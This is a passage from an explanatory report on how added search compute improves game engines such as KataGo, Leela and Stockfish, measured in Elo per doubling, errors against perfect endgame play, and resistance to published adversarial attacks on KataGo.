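The best balance depends on how much the engine will play. Suppose it uses T units of compute for training and s units for each of M moves. At a fixed rating, s is proportional to T^(−1.2), and the total, T + M × s, is smallest when

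T = 1.2 × M × s

The engine that reaches a given strength with the least total compute would therefore use slightly more for training than for all the moves it ever plays. It would be trained more and search less per move if it were meant to analyse millions of games than if it were meant to play a single match.

Jones also offers a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute wins two-thirds of the time, a gain of 120 points. Every further doubling adds another 120, so the return per doubling never diminishes. Jones found that training compute had roughly this effect on the steep part of his curves, where a tenfold increase added 500 points, or about 150 per doubling. But the model has no limit corresponding to perfect play, and in real Hex the curve has to flatten once a player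 hardly ever makes a losing move.

How much of this applies to larger games is unclear. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns for training compute in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used much smaller networks than the results from these games would predict. If the same law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger could have made them stronger in the same training time. But the law may not extend to Go, chess and shogi, which have different rules and far more possible moves. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position, so an engine with a time limit would get fewer visits.

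### Two chess curves from 2026

The clearest recent measurements for chess come from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The network has 6.3 million parameters, and it trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. To find its final strength, the author, Bertil Braun, played it against Stockfish 13 at fixed node limits. Each match had 100 games, with every one of 50 openings played once from each side. He tested each visit budget against two versions of Stockfish and used the result closer to 50%:

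| Visits per move | Rating | 95% interval | Elo per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | 1,608 to 1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400 to 2,512 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875 to 2,977 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065 to 3,163 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206 to 3,297 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points in total, half of them in the first 100 visits. Returns diminished in the strict sense, since the drop from 141 points per doubling to 57 is much too large to be chance, but the further drop to 41 is well within the margin of error. Using the other Stockfish opponent at each budget gives gains of 149, 74 and 54, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on which result Braun selected.

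The last two gains may be slightly too low because the program evaluated several positions at once to save time, four in the 10,000-visit search and 16 in the 100,000-visit search. It therefore had to choose some positions before it had the results of others, which made each visit a little less useful. As Braun notes, the curve reflects both deeper search and more parallel work.

He also trained a much smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, to imitate the large one. Its rating was 2,697 with 10,000 visits and 2,873 with 100,000, a gain of 53 points per doubling. The large network gained 41. The small network's larger gain would fit the idea that search makes up for missing knowledge, but the difference could easily be chance. Training made a much bigger difference. Even with 100,000 visits, the small network was no better than the large one with 1,000.

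Alsakka's network has 3.5 million parameters and learned from positions analysed by Stockfish rather than from self-play. Its rating was 2,448 with no search and 2,734 with 800 visits. The next four doublings of the visit count added 46, 59, 64 and 64 points, bringing the rating to 2,967 at 12,800 visits. Alsakka concludes that the gains are steady and show no sign of ending.

The average of 58 points per doubling is almost the same as Braun's 57 over a similar range. However, the individual ratings have margins of error between 76 and 115 points, larger than the gains from one doubling, so they are compatible with either a constant or a falling gain.

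Alsakka's other results show how much measured differences in strength depend on the test method. The version with 3,200 visits was 260 points better than the version with 800 when they played each other, but only 105 points better when both were tested against Stockfish. In another of his tests, with a margin of 89 points, a modified search seemed to match the ordinary one while running almost five times faster. Thousands of direct games between the two then showed that the modified search was about 200 points weaker at the same number of visits, and no better at the same thinking time.

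### Stockfish and Leela

Braun's ratings come from a calibration by Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, who tested Stockfish on a single core with anything from one node per move to 256 million. Braun's match scores make it possible to work out the rating he assigned to each version of Stockfish. For example, his network scored 53% against Stockfish with 200,000 nodes, which is an advantage of 21 points. Since he rated the network at 3,251, he must have rated that opponent at 3,230. The same calculation for all his opponents gives this curve:

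| Stockfish 13 nodes per move | Rating | Elo per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,700 | |
| 2,000 | 1,890 | 190 |
| 5,000 | 2,220 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2,470 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 2,700 | 230 |
| 50,000 | 2,960 | 197 |
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 3,230 | 130 |

Stockfish gains more from each doubling than Braun's network does at the same number of nodes or visits, because its rating starts much lower and each Stockfish node involves less work than a network visit. Braun puts the top of the calibration about 400 points above his network's best result. If that is Stockfish's rating at 256 million nodes, Stockfish gained an average of about 41 points per doubling from 200,000 nodes upwards.

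Stockfish's developers measured the gains from extra speed more precisely by simulating small speedups in self-play at normal time controls. In results reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a 16% speedup was worth 32 points with 10 seconds per side and 0.1 seconds added per move. With six times as much time, or about 2.6 doublings, it was worth 21. A 16% speedup is about 0.21 doublings, so the gain per doubling of speed fell from about 151 points to about 97, with margins of around 14 and 12 points.

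Another of their tests compared extra threads with extra time. Stockfish with eight threads was 327 points stronger than with one thread, but 66 points weaker than with one thread and eight times as much time. If these differences can be added, the eightfold increase in time was worth 393 points, or 131 per doubling, which is close to the speedup results for similar games.

Stockfish's developers measured these gains in self-play at very short time controls, and the gain was already falling quickly. Comparing these figures with Belle's 88 points per doubling therefore does not show that returns have increased since the 1980s. In its FAQ, the Stockfish project also warns that measuring differences accurately at this level usually takes tens of thousands of games.

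The evidence for Leela is much less consistent. In August 2018, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]* reported that one of Leela's networks gained only one to seven points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Another user replied that a separate test, up to 75,000 nodes, seemed to show the same trend. Measuring such a small gain to within five points would require more than 9,000 games even if half were draws, and at such long thinking times that would take an enormous amount of computing. The result makes it likely that Leela's gains had become small, but not that they had stopped.

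*Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, last updated in March 2024, covers 25,000 games between Stockfish and various Leela networks. The tester gave Stockfish half as much time as Leela, partly because he believed that fast hardware and long thinking times favoured Leela. Stockfish still scored 56.9%. The tester's belief agrees with Silver and colleagues' claim about AlphaZero, but the matches used only one time setting, so they don't test it. His belief is also compatible with the 2018 report, because Leela could gain little from another doubling while Stockfish gained even less.

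### Why Go and chess curves have different shapes

KataGo's curve looks nearly straight, while the curve for Braun's chess network bends sharply. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that a straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in playing strength. In a game without draws, a gain of k Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(k/400), so a straight line means that each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. The factor is 2.3 for KataGo's 148 points and under 1.3 for the 41 points of Braun's last step.

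Some of the difference comes from the choice of opponent, since KataGo played its own relatives and Braun's network played Stockfish. Alsakka's gain was more than twice as large in a direct match, so Braun's network would probably also show a steeper curve in self-play. But the choice of opponent can't explain all of the bending, because Stockfish's gains fell by a third even in self-play.

Draws account for more of the decline in returns to search. They explained most of the decline for Fritz, and Go has almost no draws. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reports Adam Hair's node-doubling tests with the chess engine Gaviota. When he left out the draws, the gain per doubling fell much less as the engine became stronger.

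Go also has more room for improvement. Jones found that in Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points each time he added a row and a column to the board. A large Go board probably has a similar effect, because games are longer and offer more chances to outplay an opponent. An engine can then keep gaining for many doublings before it nears perfect play.

Board size alone doesn't explain how quickly the gains from more search shrink. MoGo's gains on the 19×19 board fell far more sharply than KataGo's, although both programs used a form of Monte Carlo tree search. KataGo's network makes fewer errors in ordinary games than MoGo's playouts did, so more of its visits lead to better moves.

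Chess engines may be fairly close to their maximum rating. In a 2016 discussion of the engine Komodo, *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from self-play results to the point where another doubling of time would add nothing and every game would be a draw. He put that point at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800 on a widely used list of chess engines. He called this a guess, and expected an engine at that level to be very close to unbeatable from the normal starting position. Two copies of Komodo might also draw every game because neither could exploit the other's mistakes.

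## Testing engines against perfect play, 2021 to 2026

Researchers test engines in positions where they know the result of perfect play, which can reveal mistakes that self-play matches miss. They let the engine choose one move and check whether the move preserves that result, so they need no opponent or Elo scale.

For chess, the known results come from endgame tablebases, which cover every position with a small number of pieces, counting the kings. Programs create them by exhaustive retrograde analysis, working backwards from positions where the game is over (Chessprogramming wiki, *Endgame Tablebases*). Tablebases for up to seven pieces are complete and available on the free chess site Lichess (revoof, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*).

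*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines a blunder as a move that gives up a forced win or a forced draw. A tablebase identifies every blunder in the positions it covers, while an ordinary engine is less reliable because its preferred move may be wrong.

Such tests can change people's opinion of a program. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) gives an example from awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. After John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game, they checked the moves of two champion-level programs that people had thought almost perfect, and found that the programs had chosen correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

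### Leela's mistakes in chess endgames

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Haque (2021) tested two Leela Chess Zero networks against perfect play. One came from early in training and had a self-play rating of 1717, while the other was among the strongest available and was rated 3062. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) published part of the work in a conference paper with the same title.

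Haque chose three types of ending with three pieces and six with four, and tested every legal position in them except lost positions and those where every move led to the same result. Haque counted mirror images as one position. For five pieces, Haque took a 1% random sample of king, queen and rook against king and queen, which provided 830,716 positions after the same exclusions.

In normal play, Leela stops searching once no other move can overtake the most visited one, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes. Haque turned this feature off to keep the search closer to AlphaZero's.

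With three pieces, the strong network made five errors in 54,031 positions without search, and none with 400 visits. For the larger endings, Haque's totals give these errors per 100,000 positions:

| Visits per move | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 9,993 | 231 | 1,857 |
| 400 | 833 | 3.5 | 86 |
| 800 | 561 | 1.2 | 52 |
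| 1,600 | 388 | 0.4 | 28 |

Across 20.6 million four-piece positions, the strong network made 47,581 errors without search and 89 with 1,600 visits. Training also had a large effect, since the weak network made more errors with 1,600 visits than the strong one did without search.

From 400 visits to 1,600, each doubling removed about 65% of the strong network's remaining four-piece errors, but only about a third of the weak network's. These proportions hardly changed from one doubling to the next, although the number of errors removed fell from 465 to 160 for the strong network. An Elo curve would barely show this improvement, because at 1,600 visits the strong network chose a wrong move in only one position in 232,000, and two copies playing each other would nearly always play these endings correctly.

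The five-piece ending was much harder. At 1,600 visits, Leela failed to hold a draw in 0.105% of drawn positions and failed to keep a win in 0.011% of won positions. If the sample is representative, Leela would misplay about 23,000 positions in the complete ending.

Longer wins were not reliably harder. The longest win in this ending takes 131 plies, and Leela chose a winning first move both with and without search. In the four-piece endings, the network without search made more errors in positions whose distance from mate was rare, perhaps because it had seen fewer examples in training.

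*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes some difficult five-piece endings as far beyond even the strongest network with deep search. Haque's results support the weaker claim that Leela still got many positions wrong at 1,600 visits. When Haque let it search much longer, Leela found a winning move in one of these positions.

### When search replaces a right move

The network's first choice was correct in 19 of the 89 four-piece positions that Leela still misplayed at 1,600 visits, but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits all rejected that move. The same happened in 27 of the roughly 230 five-piece positions that it misplayed. More search made the decision worse in these positions, as it had in one of MoGo's capturing races, but such cases are extremely rare, and search corrected far more errors than it introduced.

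In one example, each side has a king and a pawn. White can win by moving the pawn two squares forward, while moving the king to b3 draws. The policy gave the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%. The value network gave the king move the higher value, 0.146 against 0.105 for the pawn move, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win.

To see why the pawn move wins, Leela had to follow a race:

1. Both pawns advance and become queens, which takes ten plies.
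2. White's queen gives two checks that force Black's king along the first rank.
3. White gives a third check from the corner. Black's king has to step off the rank, and White captures the queen behind it.

The network gave the early positions in this line values near zero, which indicates a draw. Its values rose above 0.99, indicating a win, only after the third check, 15 plies from the start. The pawn move's average value rose sharply at about 2,200 visits, and Leela chose the move from about 2,700 visits onward.

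Leela rejected the pawn move at first because the policy's influence fades as visits accumulate, and the value network misevaluated most of the early positions after it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) calls a similar disagreement in AlphaZero "policy-value misalignment", and gives an example in which the policy picks a winning move but the value network predicts a loss.

The misleading values can last through a lot of search. In one of the five-piece positions, Leela chose a winning rook move for the first 36 visits, then switched to one drawing move and later to another. It returned to a winning move only after 80,187 visits, more than 11 doublings later. Haque calls this local pathology, after the theoretical models in which deeper search makes decisions worse.

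A reliable value network can help search correct the policy's mistakes quickly. In a four-piece ending with a queen on each side, Leela's policy ranked a drawing move slightly above the winning move, but the value network rated the winning move much higher, at 0.348 against 0.007. Leela switched to the winning move after a few visits.

### Leela and Stockfish

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on three-, four- and five-piece endings, first without search. In that test, Stockfish gave up 1.47% of wins and 1.67% of draws, while Leela gave up 1.32% and 1.07%.

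Stockfish made fewer errors with three pieces and in most of the five-piece samples, while Leela did better in most four-piece endings. When the researchers gave both engines up to 400 nodes in four sets of positions where they had differed widely, both made far fewer errors, and Leela kept a smaller lead.

This doesn't show that Leela plays endings better in a real game, because 400 nodes is very few for Stockfish. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest value in a Stockfish setting designed to limit its strength.

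Breaking the errors down by type of position revealed a pattern in Stockfish's play that an average error rate would hide. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish gave up only 0.26% of wins, but 87% of those errors came in the roughly 58% of positions where White was attacking the pawn. By this count, Stockfish was about five times as likely to make an error when the pawn was under attack. In the same ending, Leela made slightly fewer errors when the pawn was under attack than when it was not.

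### Plaskett's puzzle

Tablebases don't cover positions with many pieces, but a forced checkmate also provides an exact answer. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) compared Stockfish 14 and Leela on a famous puzzle. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970. English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

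The original puzzle had a mistake that let Black escape mate, so the researchers mainly used a corrected version with one black knight on a different square. White mates in 15 moves. The solution begins with two knight checks, followed by a bishop check that lets Black's king capture the knight. White is already behind in material, so giving up the knight looks very bad until the search finds the mate.

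| Starting point | Stockfish 14 | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle position | Found mate after 1.9 billion nodes | No mate after 60 million nodes |
| After White's correct first move | Found mate after about 500 million nodes | Found mate after 5.5 million nodes |

Stockfish took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor to find a mate about 30 plies long, by which time it had reached a nominal depth of 37 plies. Maharaj and colleagues think late move reductions caused much of the delay. Stockfish probably put the bishop check near the end of its move list because other moves kept more material. It therefore had to raise the nominal depth well beyond the length of the mate before it searched that line far enough.

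Leela had trouble with the first move. Its policy gave the correct knight check a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%, but the capture received 92.5% of the search and the check only 7.4%. Based on these probabilities, the selection formula would have given the capture about twice as many visits as the check if their average values had been equal. The capture received more than 12 times as many, so the value estimates must also have favored it.

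These figures suggest that Leela may have been close to finding the mate. The correct first move received 7.4% of 60 million nodes, or about 4.4 million, and Leela needed 5.5 million to find the mate after that move. If the share had stayed the same, Leela might have found the mate after about 75 million nodes. The estimate is rough, partly because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. They show Leela giving its best evaluation to a third move, a promotion to a rook, which can have received almost none of the visits.

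Maharaj and colleagues compared the engines' computing power using a 2021 engine tournament whose hardware was meant to be fair to both. Stockfish searched about 1,084 nodes in that tournament for every one of Leela's. By that standard, Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in the test and still failed. The researchers regard Leela's much smaller node count after the first move as a sign of its strength, but at the tournament ratio, its 5.5 million nodes correspond to about 6 billion Stockfish nodes, 12 times what Stockfish needed.

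One puzzle can't establish which engine is better at finding hidden moves. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives another position in which Leela missed a forced mate after searching more than a million nodes, and argues that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. Plaskett's puzzle is an exception, since even a leading alpha-beta engine needed almost two billion nodes to solve it.

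### KataGo in solved Go endgames

Researchers can't build similar tablebases for Go, because the board fills up as the game goes on instead of emptying. But some endgames consist of separate local fights, which an exact solver can analyse one at a time:

1. The solver identifies the stones and territory that are already safe, and divides the rest of the board into independent areas.
2. It searches each area separately, including lines in which one player moves there twice in a row because the opponent played elsewhere.
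3. It calculates how much each move improves the player's position, and plays the best one. If no move is clearly best, it uses minimax to compare the leading candidates.

Husna and Müller used this method to test KataGo. They started with 22 problems by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions in which safe stones clearly separate the fights, positions from perfect games that started from nine of the modified problems, and simplified versions of one large problem, C.11. Because KataGo's choices varied between runs, they averaged five runs. The table gives the share of positions in which it chose a wrong move:

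| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 64.5% | 59.1% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 21.6% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

KataGo did much better on the last two sets, but they were also easier. Many of their positions had four to ten winning moves, while most of the original and modified problems had only one or two.

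Husna and Müller then doubled the budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still got about 40% of the original and modified problems wrong at the highest budget. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. This decline is weak evidence of a general effect, because each of the 22 problems accounts for 4.5 percentage points and the results varied considerably between runs. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo's correct choices in several problems were largely due to chance.

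In a longer search of the modified version of C.11, KataGo began choosing one of the four winning moves after 1,600 visits. With more search, its estimate of that move's value fell and it switched to a losing move. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so the search never distinguished them from the winning moves.

*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo never found the only winning move in problem C.3, even with 200,000 visits. Its policy gave this move a probability of 10%, and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The search switched between the losing moves and estimated White's winning chance at 30% to 34%, when it should have been 100%.

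Husna and Müller found that KataGo had particular difficulty with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. Extra visits do little to correct a mistake that the network keeps repeating. The older playout programs had the same problem with pairs of safe groups.

### From single moves to whole games

Errors in single moves accumulate over a game. Husna and Müller had KataGo play White against the exact solver from 120 theoretically won perfect-game positions. KataGo won 109 games and lost 11, a failure rate of 9.2%, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. With 100 visits, KataGo had chosen a wrong move in only 1.7% of such positions. The higher failure rate over whole games is plausible because winning requires several correct moves in a row. If each move had an independent 1.7% chance of error, a player who needed six correct moves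 would fail about 10% of the time.

KataGo used 500 visits in these matches according to the paper, but 100 according to Husna's thesis and the 2024 slides. This discrepancy makes the matches unsuitable for measuring returns to search. Even with 100 visits, though, KataGo had a strong network and started every game in a winning position.

Counting only moves that change the winner also hides smaller mistakes. In the perfect-game positions that had a single best type of move, KataGo with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time, but the best type only 85% of the time. In a game with a larger margin, these mistakes might lose points without changing the result.

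Solved positions are much simpler than most positions in a chess or Go game, so engines' error rates on them don't carry over to the rest of the game. Leela's error rate at 1,600 visits was about 65 times as high in the five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones, but nobody can extrapolate from that to a full board. A chess engine can also avoid these particular errors by consulting a tablebase during play.

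Haque's tests gave every suitable position equal weight, whether or not it was likely to occur in a game. An opponent who can steer the game would aim for positions that the engine misplays. The engine's average error rate matters less to that opponent than whether they can reach any of those positions.

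## What an average-strength curve can and cannot say about worst-case errors

A rising strength curve shows that an engine plays better on average, but it doesn't show that the engine's worst errors have gone away. KataGo's rating keeps rising as it gets more visits, which suggests that it makes fewer mistakes, but an opponent might still find some to exploit however much KataGo searches.

This argument assumes that results are transitive, so that an engine that beats strong players also beats weak ones. It also assumes that the games used to produce the curve resemble those an adversary would play, and that extra search corrects all kinds of errors at about the same rate.

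KataGo is the best test case because researchers have measured both its strength curve and its results against adversaries. In Wang and colleagues' main attack, called cyclic, the adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million.

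### Do stronger players always beat weaker ones?

There are good reasons to expect transitive results among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares games to a spinning top whose height represents strength and whose width represents rock-paper-scissors cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where many players of similar strength have styles that counter one another, and narrows towards the tip, where skill decides nearly every game. The paper found this shape in nine games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

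The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy encodes its own number in its early moves on one half of the board. Once both numbers have been revealed, the strategy assigned to lose does so deliberately. No sensible player would do this, so the proof is compatible with transitive results among strong players.

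The cyclic adversary fits this explanation less easily, since it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after finishing more than 2,300 games.

In a simplified version of the spinning top, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must fit inside a single layer, so KataGo would share a layer with the amateurs who beat its adversary. KataGo may be much further from the tip than its rating suggests, so this doesn't refute the theory. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles may cause more trouble for trained programs than for people, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2.

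Transitivity is therefore a reasonable assumption for a rating list whose members all try to beat everyone else, but not for a player trained to beat one opponent. Such a player won't necessarily find a stronger victim harder to beat. One adversary won almost every game against a late KataGo network playing without search, but by the end of its training it won only about 22% of its games against an earlier, weaker network.

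### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

That adversary used a simpler trick than the cyclic attack. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. After KataGo's final move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

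The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions can't have been inherently difficult to judge. The researchers think KataGo misjudged them because they were very different from the games it had trained on.

The cyclic attack produced similar errors even when KataGo searched. For most of the game, KataGo's predictions with 4,096 visits were much less accurate than in self-play. It typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move before it.

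A simple model shows why a self-play curve could miss a weakness like this. Suppose that blind-spot positions arise in only 1 of every 100,000 self-play games, and that an engine with N visits loses from them with probability h(N). An adversary reaches one in 95% of its games and loses all the others. Then

adversary's win rate = 0.95 × h(N)

Now let a copy of the engine with 2N visits play a copy with N visits. Suppose it scores 64% in ordinary games, which is a gain of 100 Elo points. If the rare blind-spot positions always arise against the copy with more visits, its overall score is

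0.99999 × 0.64 + 0.00001 × (1 − h(2N))

If h(2N) falls from 1 to 0, the engine has completely fixed its blind spot, but its score rises by only 0.001 percentage points, or less than 0.01 Elo points. A tester would need about nine billion games to detect that gain.

The next table compares two imaginary engines that both gain 100 points per doubling in self-play. Each doubling halves h(N) in the first engine but lowers it by only 5% in the second.

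| Visits | Rating gained in self-play (both engines) | Adversary's win rate, first engine | Adversary's win rate, second engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 24% | 86% |
| 16,000 | 400 | 6% | 77% |
| 64,000 | 600 | 1.5% | 70% |

The two self-play curves differ by less than a tenth of a point, so nobody could tell from them which engine is safer.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for KataGo, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, which at this rate would have included a blind-spot position about 570 times. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, which is 80 times the invented rate. Five months later, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new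 network with only 32 visits. The adversary started winning again after more training, but its initial failure suggests that KataGo had previously trained on too few of these positions to learn how to handle them.

### What 10,000 games without a loss can prove

Testers could also look for blind spots directly, by counting losses of a particular kind. Suppose an engine plays 10,000 games and never loses in this way. If the true rate of such losses is p, the probability of seeing none is

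(1 − p)^10,000

This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95% confident that such losses occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 games.

In the model, the true rate of such losses in self-play is at most 0.001%, so a test of 10,000 games would miss the blind spot about 90% of the time. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 0.001% would take about 300,000 games without such a loss.

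More importantly, the bound applies only to games against the same opponents. It treats the 10,000 games as a random sample, but an adversary's games come from a different population. An engine could have a perfect record over 300,000 self-play games and still lose 95% of its games to an adversary.

KataGo had a good record of this kind. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Haque avoided the sampling problem by checking Leela on every position in four-piece endings, but nobody can check every position on a full Go board.

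### Which errors extra search corrects

The model doesn't specify how quickly h(N) falls. The adversary's declining win rate is only indirect evidence of this, because the win rate could fall for reasons unrelated to KataGo's judgement. The adversary normally plans its moves as if KataGo didn't search, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it has more visits. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, but is no better at recognising it.

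To avoid these problems, they tested KataGo on fixed positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. They also tested six positions in which that chance came just three moves before the capture. The table shows in how many positions KataGo preferred a winning move:

| Visits | Last-chance positions (of 10) | Three moves before capture (of 6) |
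|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Search clearly improved KataGo's judgement, but some errors took far more search to correct than others. The last of the six positions needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in each of five positions taken from games it had lost with 1 million visits.

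The same type of mistake could take 5,000 visits to correct or more than a billion. We can't estimate how common the difficult positions are from so few examples, all from games that KataGo lost. But these examples do show that search doesn't correct all errors at about the same rate.

An adversary can also learn to favor difficult positions. The version that produced the ten positions had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits, while a later version trained against as many as 131,072. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by each version. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it against the earlier version and 8.4 moves before it against the later one, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger.

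This means that h(N) depends on the adversary as well as the engine. Suppose an engine has several types of error. Type i arises in a share r_i of ordinary games, and an adversary who aims for it can reach it in a share a_i. If a game contains at most one such error, then

losses in ordinary games = r_1 × h_1(N) + r_2 × h_2(N) + …

best adversary's win rate = the largest of a_1 × h_1(N), a_2 × h_2(N), …

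Extra search can steadily reduce the sum by correcting common errors, even if the largest term in the second line barely changes. Once search corrects the error that the adversary relies on, the adversary can retrain and switch to the next best one.

### How much protection search provides

Several attacks stop working when the victim searches more. KataGo without search lost 45% of its games as Black to a simple script that played random moves near the edge of the board. The script no longer worked well once KataGo had four visits, and the passing trick failed at 32 visits. Other attacks kept working with more search than that. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a KataGo network against new adversaries. One adversary won 81% of games against this network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

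Search also increases the computing power needed to train an attack. The adversary that used the passing trick took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo, while the cyclic adversary took 14%. The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but many were against a victim with a large search budget, and the attacker also has to compute the victim's moves. When Tseng and colleagues attacked their hardened network, quadrupling its visits from 256 to 1,024 required slightly more than four times as much training.

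Wang and colleagues accept that, in theory, an engine with unlimited search would evaluate every move perfectly and so would not have this weakness.

Extra search is a difficult defense in practice because the attacker trains only once, while the defender has to search more on every move. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its games to an adversary using 600 visits. The Go expert on the team also learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each had 100,000 visits.

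KataGo also improves slowly against the adversary as its search grows. The adversary's win rates imply that KataGo gained about 41 Elo points per doubling between 4,096 and 10 million visits, compared with 148 in the self-play extrapolation for an older network. At that rate, KataGo would need another 16 or 17 doublings to reduce the adversary's win rate to 5%. The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the number of doublings needed could be anywhere from about 11 to 27. Even 11 would require about three months of thinking per move.

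Tseng and colleagues use self-play as a benchmark. They fix the search budget of one copy of the victim and measure how quickly another copy's results improve as it searches more. If the victim improves much more slowly against an adversary, they conclude that its inference-compute robustness is weak. They tested several networks meant to resist attacks, and all of them failed this test against the strongest adversaries, needing more search to beat an adversary than to beat a copy of themselves.

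People who emphasise the benefits of search and people who emphasise its limits can agree on all of these results. Wang and colleagues emphasise both, calling search a practical tool for making an engine more robust but not a full solution. The disagreement is about which attackers and search budgets matter. If the attacker has a fixed strategy, extra search helps, and so does a little training on the positions it produces. If the attacker can retrain after seeing the defence, the attacker has the advantage in the published tests at any budget practical for a normal game. The tests don't show whether attackers could keep up at much higher budgets, where every training game takes more computation.

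### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

Like a rising curve, a curve that levels off can't prove that exploitable errors are disappearing. It may level off because the engine already plays perfectly, or because extra search can't correct the errors that remain. In either case, a copy with twice the search budget scores about 50% against the original, so the Elo gain per doubling is close to zero.

Search hardly reduced some errors, such as Fuego's trouble with two safe groups. If every game depended on such groups, Fuego's self-play curve would be flat even though the program was still far from perfect play.

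Researchers need a reference point outside the curve to tell the two explanations apart. Jones had MoHex, a perfect Hex player. Laskos had no such reference when he estimated where Komodo's rating would stop rising, so his estimate can't show how close Komodo would be to perfect play at that point.

The results of individual games provide a partial check. Perfect play from a given starting position always leads to the same result. In Go, where draws are very rare, if the curve was flat but Black and White both won games from the same start, that would prove the engine was still making decisive errors. Getting the same result every time wouldn't prove that it had stopped making them, since two copies with the same blind spot could repeat the same wrong result.

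A curve that is still rising is easier to interpret, because when a copy with twice the search wins clearly more games, the other copy must be making mistakes that cost it games. KataGo's nearly straight line is therefore evidence that it still made many errors at the budgets on the chart, at least in every match except the one with the highest budget on both sides.

### Longer reasoning in language models

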